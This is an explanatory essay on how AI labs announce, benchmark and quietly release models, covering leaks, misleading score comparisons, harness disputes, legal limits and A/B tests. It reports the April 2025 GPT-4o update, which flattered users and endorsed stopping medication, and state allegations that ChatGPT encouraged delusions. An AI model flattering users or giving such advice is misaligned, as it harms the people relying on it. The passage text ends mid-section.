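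In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, with a leading score on a benchmark index, before the public could use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, mocked the company in *AI #192* (2026) for making people wait weeks to try the model. He also wrote that Carbon looked like a large leap over Gemini 4 Argon, which was two weeks old, and that his review of Argon was now largely obsolete. The announcement therefore drew attention away from Google's newest available model to one that the public could not yet use.

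Labs can also give selected people an early look. Altman told VIP customers at an Astra preview, which the technology journalist Alex Heath attended, that the model would probably be the first to invent things "in a way that matters," and called this "a very AGI-like thing," according to Axios (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recorded a long conversation with the newsletter Stratechery before the announcement, and Stratechery published it the day after the announcement as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Early access gives readers more considered coverage than rushed first impressions. It also lets the lab choose who will be well informed on the first day, and gives commentators who want another invitation a reason to write favorably.

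That reason isn't always strong enough. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, the AI researcher Matt Shumer took eight minutes to call it basically unusable. The developer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, based partly on an 11-day test. *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, an article from the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), reports both reactions. It is dated one week after the launch, so Browne must have started his test before the public could use the model. Shumer almost certainly had early access too.

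### Leaks and the rumor network

Rumors create a lot of anticipation that labs don't have to pay for. Axios described in August 2026 how larger accounts pass on what leakers post. Other accounts find their own material. TestingCatalog, with 73,000 followers, posts about unreleased models and features, and Tibor Blaho, with 39,400, shares what he learns from reverse engineering, or taking software apart to see how it works. Neither needs a tip from inside a lab, because companies often put code for a new feature into an app before they switch it on.

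The rumors vary in quality. When Axios wrote, one rumor was that Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5, probably called Fable 5.1, on some users' accounts. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within weeks. Around the same time Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had finished training Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

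Lab employees publicly give the network material for speculation, as Altman did when he referred to the mystery chatbot in 2024. In 2026 an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding tool, set off so much speculation about Astra's release date that some people turned to numerology. It isn't clear that the employee meant to hint at anything, and fans this keen will read clues into ordinary posts. I have found no documented case of a lab secretly passing information to the leak accounts. It would be easy to do and hard to trace, but the network would probably keep speculating without it.

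### Asking people to expect less

Rumors can also raise expectations that a lab has no plan to meet. Before the May 2024 event, Reuters reported that OpenAI was about to announce a search engine, and others hoped for GPT-5. OpenAI denied both, and Google's share price rose slightly on the news that it would not face a new search competitor that Monday. Altman's own denial also raised hopes for an unspecified product. BGR's *OpenAI's Monday ChatGPT Announcement Isn't Search* (2024) quotes him as saying that the announcement was "not gpt-5, not a search engine," but that the new work "feels like magic to me."

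Altman did something similar on January 20, 2025. He complained on X that the hype there was "out of control again," said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and asked people to cut their expectations 100x. In the same post, he promised "some very cool stuff." He had helped create the hype about two weeks earlier, when he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

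A company that benefits from excitement might still want less of it, mainly because people judge a launch against their expectations. Over the following two weeks OpenAI released a web-browsing agent, a small reasoning model and a research tool, which were useful but would have looked feeble to anyone waiting for AGI. OpenAI also lost little by correcting the rumor, which was so specific that it would have been proved false within weeks anyway. Altman gained some credibility by correcting it himself. I doubt that this shows a general preference for modesty, because he was teasing GPT-5 by that summer.

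In September 2026 he also tried to lower expectations about speed. He told Axios that from then on OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety." OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month fits this statement. The company also released three smaller models that month, which doesn't contradict the statement but meant that customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

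### How often labs release models

The number of releases depends heavily on what counts as a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted publicly available flagship models and major new versions from the start of 2023 to June 2026. It left out minor updates so that labs couldn't raise their totals by inflating version numbers.

| Lab | Releases, 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the last four quarters |
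|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled over the period, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. The counting rule is imprecise, since the count includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which others might call minor updates. Counting every new model would give a much higher figure, as OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least three launch days in September 2026 alone.

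SwiftAlerts made the chart to test a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that labs able to use AI to improve their own AI should ship faster and faster. The figures fit that idea, but SwiftAlerts says they also fit more funding, better management, or a decision to ship more often. A lab can also split one large improvement into three launches.

### Whether buyers can keep up

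Zhen Lu, who runs the cloud computing company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue is a real thing" and that companies had to "make noise" in such a frothy market. Suresh Vasudevan of Clockwork Systems said that testing models uses computing power his startup needs, so if it wants to compare ten for a task, it may test only five.

Surveys suggest that changing AI vendors is harder than managers think. In a February 2026 Zapier survey of 542 US executives, 89% believed they could switch within a month, but 58% of those who had tried said the move had failed or taken far more effort than expected. In a Dataiku and Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers, 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI vendor or platform in the previous 18 months. Zapier and Dataiku both sell products that help companies use several AI vendors, so they have an interest in these results.

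Other buyers seem to keep up easily. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from Vercel, a hosting company for web developers, showing that most of its AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. The findings are compatible if Vercel's customers are mostly programmers who can change models by editing a line of code. Moving to the same lab's next model is also much easier than changing labs. Large companies often deal with the problem by avoiding long commitments to any model. Several business leaders told Axios in *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) that their IT teams were doing this so that they could switch when a different model took the lead.

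In TMTPost, Xia Qi blames the labs, arguing that releases have become performance targets in themselves. The article's headline calls the result "release inflation" and plays on two Chinese phrases, one for handing in an exam paper and one for doing a job just to get it over with. Google had just gone through Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and people online joked that it was collecting the periodic table. Xia complains that every launch has the same demonstrations of slides, spreadsheets and code and the same claim that costs have fallen again, while ordinary users notice less and less difference.

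Xia also thinks that OpenAI rushed GPT-6.2 Astra out for financial reasons. It appeared two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and OpenAI promoted a cost of $2.89 per task, about 5% of the figure for Claude Fable 5.2. Xia reads this as a message to investors that OpenAI's losses, $10.9 billion in the third quarter, were under control. That is plausible, but the low price may also have been meant to attract customers. OpenAI had also given up an October launch to spend about another month on the model, which would be strange if it only wanted to hit a release date. The broader complaint about sameness is more convincing.

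### Decisions for a release planner

Someone planning a release has to decide when to start talking about it, whether to name a date, and how to react if a rival launches first. Each option suits some situations and has a warning sign.

| Option | When it makes sense | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announce early | Large customers are about to commit to a rival | Customers put off buying the current model, or keep asking for a date that staff can't give |
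| Announce only when ready | Tests could still stop the release | Leaks have set expectations before the lab has said anything |
| Fix a date | Partners and customers need time to prepare | Staff shorten tests to meet it |
| Leave the date open | The remaining work is hard to predict | Executives keep saying "soon," and people study employees' posts for clues |
| Answer a rival at once | The model has already passed its tests | Early testers report serious faults that the lab already knew about |
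| Wait | The rival's news would drown out the launch | Customers sign long contracts without having seen the lab's model |

The order of the decisions matters more than any one of them. Anthropic could move its February launch by 15 minutes at almost no risk because the model was finished. OpenAI set GPT-4o's date before the catastrophic-risk tests had begun, so a bad result would have meant cancelling an event and a party to which it had already invited people. A lab can avoid that by finishing the tests before looking at what rivals are doing that week.

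## Claims made on launch day and how to check them

Outright fraud is rare in launch claims, as Chan points out. A misleading claim usually combines a real test score with an unfair comparison. The lab may have given its own model more attempts than the rival's, or shown only the tests its model did well on. The details are often in a footnote or a technical report, which far fewer people read than the headline.

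### Gemini Ultra's 90%

Google announced its first Gemini models on December 6, 2023. It said the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 86.4% for GPT-4. It also said Ultra was the first model to beat human experts, who scored about 89.8%.

The two models had taken the test differently. GPT-4 answered each question once, after seeing five sample questions with answers. Ultra answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), calls this method "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought." If the most common answer had a large enough share of the 32, it became the final answer. Otherwise, the final answer was the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. With a 60% threshold, for example, at least 20 of the 32 answers would have to match. Google tuned the threshold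 separately for each model.

The same report contains the figures for a fairer comparison:

| How the model answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer with written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers with Google's rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the method that Google had devised, leading by 2.7 points when both models used it. With five examples and one answer, it trailed by 2.7 points. Ultra gained more from Google's method than GPT-4 did, but the single-answer results are more useful to most customers, because a chatbot normally answers a question once, and generating 32 answers costs roughly 32 times as much.

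Outsiders couldn't check Ultra's score at the time because Google did not release the model until February 2024, but they could test the smaller Gemini Pro. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) reported MMLU scores for Pro slightly below Google's. Such small gaps are common when someone else reruns a test, so they don't suggest dishonesty. The paper also found that Pro chose option D too often and did worse than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on most MMLU subjects.

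The launch also included a video in which Gemini seemed to chat aloud with a person about drawings and hand gestures in real time. Bloomberg's Parmy Olson reported the next day that Google had made it using still frames and typed prompts. In one scene, Gemini appears to recognize rock, paper, scissors from someone's moving hand. In its own write-up, Google showed that it had given the model pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in a caption that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the prompts were typed. Google replied, correctly, that the prompts and outputs were real, but the video suggested that Gemini could follow live speech and video, which Google hadn't demonstrated.

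### Selected tests and awkward comparisons

OpenAI used a milder version of the same technique for GPT-4o in May 2024. Its launch post compared GPT-4o's MMLU score of 88.7%, achieved with written reasoning, with rivals' scores achieved without it. Chan found that GPT-4o scored 87.2% without written reasoning. The caption disclosed GPT-4o's method but did not make clear that the other models had used a different one. The post also left out four of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3 two months earlier, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on those.

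A single average score can hide an important weakness. Google's PaLM beat one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on MMLU, 69.6% to 65%, but was much worse at coding and mathematics. Chan used the OpenAI model to write research code.

Labs can't always make a fair comparison, even if they want to. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with year-old GPT-4 scores, but companies often update their models and withdraw old versions, so a rival may be unable to rerun the test on the right version.

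The choice of statistical method can also make a result look smaller, which can benefit a lab when the test measures danger. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether it helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. The model improved experts' results at every stage. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate experiments and required stronger evidence for each one, which is a standard way to avoid false alarms. It reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together gave a significant effect for experts.

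### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The main dispute over a launch score in 2026 was about a set of puzzle games. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

A model plays the games through software called a harness, which passes it each new screen, sends back its moves and determines how much it remembers. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized this harness for deleting the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had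 the model summarize old material instead of losing it, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. In its tests with Duke University, which The Decoder also described, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's settings are less suspect because they contain no knowledge of any game. They also match what customers use, so a developer may learn more from the score with those settings than from the standard one.

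In ARC Prize's tests, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, at a cost of about $19,000. With those features, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none." OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score."

People widely compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site's launch coverage had made the same comparison. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still a huge improvement in two months. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in capability but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI."

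The choice of harness later changed which company was ahead. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's November launch that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That run used the harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

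| Model | Standard harness | Top score on ARC Prize's list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable led Astra by almost nine points on the same harness, although comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79%, which came from different harnesses, would suggest that Astra was far ahead. ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't label the harness behind Fable's 97.7%, though it can't be the standard run that produced 79%. The top scores are also too close to 100% to reveal much. Between September and November, Astra's best score could rise by only a tenth of a point, while its standard score rose by almost eight.

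Comparisons with people need the same care. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from its records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's claim means that every game is within human ability, not that a typical person plays them all well.

### Scores that changed after publication

Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five numbers after publishing it. According to The Next Web, Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later went back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's listed score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes helped competitors, but most favored Astra.

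Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies training data, told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. Edits like these could result from benchmaxxing or from innocent last-minute changes. Chen proposed adding a note saying what changed, which would help readers in either case.

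The hallucination rate is hard to interpret even when it does not change. Reuel and Hardy found that Astra's system card did not state how many questions OpenAI's test contained. On a different knowledge test, the independent firm Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51%, down from 92% for the previous model. A reader who knows only the everyday meaning of "hallucination" could take either percentage as the share of answers that are false.

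### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. It advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website that rates models by having visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. But the version that ranked second was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and people could not download it. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd.

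LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please voters, and LMArena then tightened its own rules. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged the results.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4, and that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company can use such data to train a model to suit the site's voters.

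Testing many variants raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose 27 equally good models each get a rating with a typical random error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. More votes after release would gradually remove that error, but not the advantage of a chatty style that voters like and a programmer may not want.

LMArena's operators disputed several of the study's figures. They said any developer could test models before release, that they had published this policy a year earlier, and that a company that chose to submit more models was not treating others unfairly. They rejected the proposal to publish scores for unreleased variants, because nobody outside could try those models, but agreed to change how the site chose which models to show. Their defense is stronger on whether developers had equal access than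 on whether the published rankings are informative, since a reader who sees one score still doesn't know whether it was the best of two attempts or of 27.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then head of OpenAI's science team, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation." On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

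Finding those papers was useful, since some were so obscure that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed them. But proving something new is a different and more impressive ability than searching the literature, and OpenAI's staff had claimed it without asking Bloom.

The episode led many people to conclude, wrongly, that AI was nowhere near solving open problems. Less than a year later, by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had been working on for decades. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September, and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. An exaggerated claim shows that the speaker was careless or wanted attention, but readers can infer very little from it about how soon the claim will come true.

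### When overstatement breaks the law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It looks at the overall impression, so a true number can still be deceptive, even with a footnote. A company also needs reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it.

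The law gives vague boasts more freedom than factual claims because it assumes that customers don't rely on them. OpenAI's launch post called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." "Most intelligent" is probably a vague boast, while the 99.9% score is a factual claim. "Aligned" is harder to classify. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, note that the word suggests harmony with human values to the public but usually refers to much narrower technical measures. They use the term "glosslighting" for cases where a speaker benefits from the everyday meaning of such a word and can retreat to the technical one if challenged.

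In April 2025, the FTC applied the rule to a test score. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general writing, because its developers had built it for academic text. Workado settled before any court ruled on the allegation, and agreed not to make accuracy claims without evidence.

Securities law forbids false or misleading statements about facts that would matter to someone buying or selling shares, whether the company is private or listed. Investors suing for fraud generally have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. They neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. In April 2025 federal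 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were completing them by hand.

These cases involve AI that allegedly did not exist or did not work as advertised. A misleading benchmark chart would be harder to challenge, because the lab can usually point to a real test and a footnote. But Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes misleading claims riskier for the company, since many more people can now say they bought its shares because of something it claimed.

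Regulators have so far paid more attention to frontier labs' claims about safety. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It had not accused either company of breaking the law.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states. The states still have to prove both that ChatGPT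 was unsafe in these ways and that OpenAI's statements misled people about it.

### A procedure for checking a launch claim

A buyer or journalist can check most launch claims in under an hour, starting with the number in the headline.

1. Check that every model in the comparison had the same setup. Look for the number of attempts, the examples in the prompt, the reasoning level and the harness. When Anthropic said Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models at controlling a simulated robot, it specified that they had used the same harness. If a post doesn't say, assume that the lab chose the settings that suited its own model.

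2. Look for a run by someone else, preferably on questions the lab hasn't seen. ARC Prize verifies a score only if it comes from its own run on a hidden test set. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same as the model it replaced, which was much less exciting than OpenAI's post. An independent run can still use a setup that favors one company, so repeat the first check.

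3. Find the cost and time per task. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November with a score of 65, but O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Mowshowitz notes that at a lower effort setting it tied with its rivals at 62. TecStudio put GPT-6.2 Astra's cost at about $4 per task. For 1,000 routine tasks that is $4,000 instead of $26,540. For one difficult legal or engineering problem, the extra $22 hardly matters.

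4. Ask what the lab left out. Compare the list of benchmarks with the lab's previous launch and with its competitors'. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a slogan about AGI, which it defines partly by economically valuable work, but EconoTimes (2026) noted that the company reported no result on GDPval, its own test of such work. Some of the charts for GPT-6.2 showed only OpenAI's models. A missing result isn't proof of a bad one, but it is a good thing to ask the lab about.

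5. Confirm that customers get the model that took the test. Match the exact version name, reasoning level and tools. Llama 4 failed this check outright. One of the revised scores in OpenAI's Astra post, for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a reasoning level that OpenAI did not sell. Astra's 99.9% passes, because any developer can turn on the memory features behind it, but someone who connects the model to older software without them may get something closer to the 62.7% version.

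If a claim fails one of these checks, it is better to judge the model by the closest fair number than by the headline one. By that number, Gemini Ultra was slightly behind instead of ahead, while GPT-6 Astra was still an eightfold improvement over the previous model. When no fair number exists, a small trial on the buyer's own work is more useful than the published chart, especially if the models are only a point or two apart.

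## Releasing a model quietly

When a lab releases a model quietly, it makes few claims for anyone to check. Users may not know that the model is new, or even which model it is, so they have to judge it by its answers. Labs release models quietly in five main ways.

| Route | What users know | How the lab can back out |
|---|---|---|
| Research preview | The model's name, and that it is unfinished | Change or close it, having promised little |
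| Stealth test on a comparison site | That they are trying something, but not what | Remove the entry |
| Switch for a fraction of users | Usually nothing | Send everyone back to the old model |
| Silent update under the same name | Usually nothing | Restore the previous version |
| Weights posted with little text | The model's name and its files | It can't, once people have copies |

A lab switches a fraction of users by randomly sending some accounts or requests to the new model and the rest to the old one. It then compares the two groups, for example by how often people press the thumbs-up button or return the next day. Engineers call this an A/B test. A silent update is often the last step of such a test, when the lab raises the new model's share to 100%.

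### ChatGPT's modest launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with a blog post that called it a research preview and asked for feedback. The team later told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had already been selling similar models to programmers, and that the new one was mainly easier to use. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," said Liam Fedus, who worked on it. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. According to The Atlantic, staff had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

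OpenAI was also in a hurry. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that executives had planned to wait for GPT-4 but worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. In mid-November 2022 they told staff to prepare an older, unreleased chatbot, and the work took 13 days.

The people who would have to deal with ChatGPT got no warning. On December 5, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong. Helen Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of the launch from Twitter. A few weeks' notice would have helped teachers and moderators, but OpenAI would have had to recognize that they needed it.

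### DeepSeek's bare downloads

The Chinese lab DeepSeek sometimes released a model without announcing it. In December 2024 it put the weights of its V3 model on Hugging Face before publishing any description of it, as Willison noted on his blog at the time. Within days it published a technical report with the model's design and an estimated cost of $5.6 million for the final training run. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a paper but no launch event. The stock market reacted a week later, on January 27, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

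DeepSeek did little to promote V3 but disclosed much more about it than OpenAI had about GPT-4, and anyone with enough hardware could run and test the model themselves. Downloading a model also protects users from silent updates, because the copy on their own computer doesn't change.

DeepSeek was less forthcoming about its updates. On March 24, 2025, it posted a new version of V3 with an empty description page. In May it told users in a WeChat group about a "minor" trial upgrade to R1. According to figures that DeepSeek published soon afterwards, the upgrade raised R1's score on a mathematics competition from 70% to 87.5%. The model also used about 23,000 tokens per question instead of 12,000, which could have raised bills for customers who paid by the token.

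### Stealth tests

Labs run many of their stealth tests on LMArena, which reveals the models' names only after visitors have voted. A code name hides what the lab is about to release. The lab doesn't need one to get a fair result, because the voting is blind for every model.

In mid-August 2025 an image editor called "nano-banana" appeared on the site. It was unusually good at changing one part of a photo while keeping a person's face recognizable. Users guessed it was Google's, and Google employees encouraged them by posting banana emoji. Google confirmed it on August 26, when it released the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. By then the secret test was publicizing the model, and Google kept using the nickname.

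Stealth tests also happen on services for programmers. In April 2025 OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, offered a free model called Quasar Alpha and warned that its unnamed maker would log what people typed. The model turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Users had given their data in exchange for free access without knowing which company was receiving it.

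In September 2026 Google apparently put an unreleased flagship model on LMArena under the name of a product already on sale. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) had announced the real Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper mid-range model, on September 2. About two weeks later, a second "gemini-3.8-flash" appeared on LMArena. It was plainly better than the real one at drawing, web design and 3D scenes, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* (2026). Many developers concluded that it was Gemini 4 Pro, Google's long-awaited next flagship. On September 18 IT之家 passed on users' reports that its internal code name was Argon.

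They were right about the code name. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the flagship on September 30. The next day 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Google had confirmed Argon was the model behind the label. That confirmation rests on a single article, so it is weaker than Google's public statement about nano-banana, but the code name is good evidence too.

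Other parts of the rumor were wrong. A widely shared chart gave the hidden model 88.7% on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding test, while Google's own figure for Argon was 77.9%. 虎嗅网 had warned that the chart's scores for GPT-6 Astra didn't match the official ones, and that it conflicted with a leaked screenshot supposedly from Google's servers. 新智元 still ran the headline *刚刚，Gemini 4 Pro偷跑上线！碾压Astra和Fable*, which says the model crushed Astra and Fable, so Google benefited from excitement over claims it hadn't made and wouldn't have to defend.

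Any visitor to LMArena could have come across Argon two weeks before its launch. At launch, only security specialists in Google's Fairwind program could use it. Their version lacked the usual cybersecurity guardrails, which the LMArena version presumably had.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in the usage records

On November 1, 2026, a user of OpenAI's Codex posted a screenshot that seemed to show an unannounced model. According to 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026), the menu offered GPT-6 Astra, but the account's usage record listed "gpt-6.2-astra" for 19.8% of its use. Several other users reported the same identifier, so a display error on one account is unlikely. The headline of 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测* (2026) gave the figure as 19.8% of Codex traffic, but the screenshot covered only one account.

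Users inferred that OpenAI was running an A/B test. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and on November 6 EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) still treated the new models as unverified. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The launch confirmed that the model existed, but not that OpenAI had been serving it to customers under its predecessor's name. An A/B test is still the most natural explanation, because a usage record is supposed to show which model was used.

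Stray model identifiers are good evidence that a release is coming, but weaker evidence of which version it will be. GPT-5.5 appeared briefly in Codex in April 2026 and launched within days (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In September, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, thought they had found a "claude-opus-5-2", but Anthropic then released Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic's website code contained the name Mythos 5.5, but the Mythos and Fable models the company released that month were both version 5.2.

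### Why labs keep quiet

The best reason to release a model quietly is to get better feedback. People who don't know that a model is new use it for their ordinary work, and their opinion isn't inflated by a launch video. Switching a fraction of users to the new model works well for this, but a public stealth test works only until someone notices the model. By September 18, many people trying the fake "3.8 Flash" were hoping to find a breakthrough, and they asked it for showpieces like a pagoda built from 3D blocks.

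A modest launch also keeps expectations low and makes a model easier to withdraw. If a research preview disappoints, few people feel cheated, and if a model does badly in an anonymous test, the lab can drop it without comment. Anonymous testing also lets a lab try many variants and publish only the best score, as Meta did with Llama 4.

Many updates are also too small to need a launch event. If a model has become slightly better at spreadsheets, a line in the release notes is enough, and buyers already complain about too many launches. But the lab may be wrong about how small a change is.

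Avoiding the attention of rivals and regulators is a weaker reason to release a model quietly, because a good model soon attracts it anyway. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app ten days after R1 came out.

Quiet tests also raise the question of when a lab must publish its risk report under California's SB 53. The law's exemption for development and evaluation probably covers an LMArena test, but it is harder to apply to a model that does a fifth of a paying customer's work. If OpenAI was using GPT-6.2 Astra that way on November 1, the report was arguably due then, more than two weeks before the launch.

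### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The release notes mentioned subtle changes to how the model responded. Users soon found that it praised almost anything, including bad business ideas and, in one widely shared example, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

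OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, the longer one published on May 2. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the one that limited flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users seemed to prefer it in an A/B test. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later said was wrong.

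The A/B test missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the problem was that people liked them too much. A longer trial might have caught this, but a larger one with the same measure probably would not have.

OpenAI also said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail. It promised to communicate about future updates whether or not they seemed subtle. By its own count, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, all under the same name. If OpenAI had announced this update, the model would have been just as flattering, but users would have known that the extra praise came from a change in the model rather than from better ideas.

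### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's failure a few months later was harder to see, because the company hadn't meant to change its models at all. In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude had got worse. In a report on September 17, Anthropic blamed three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

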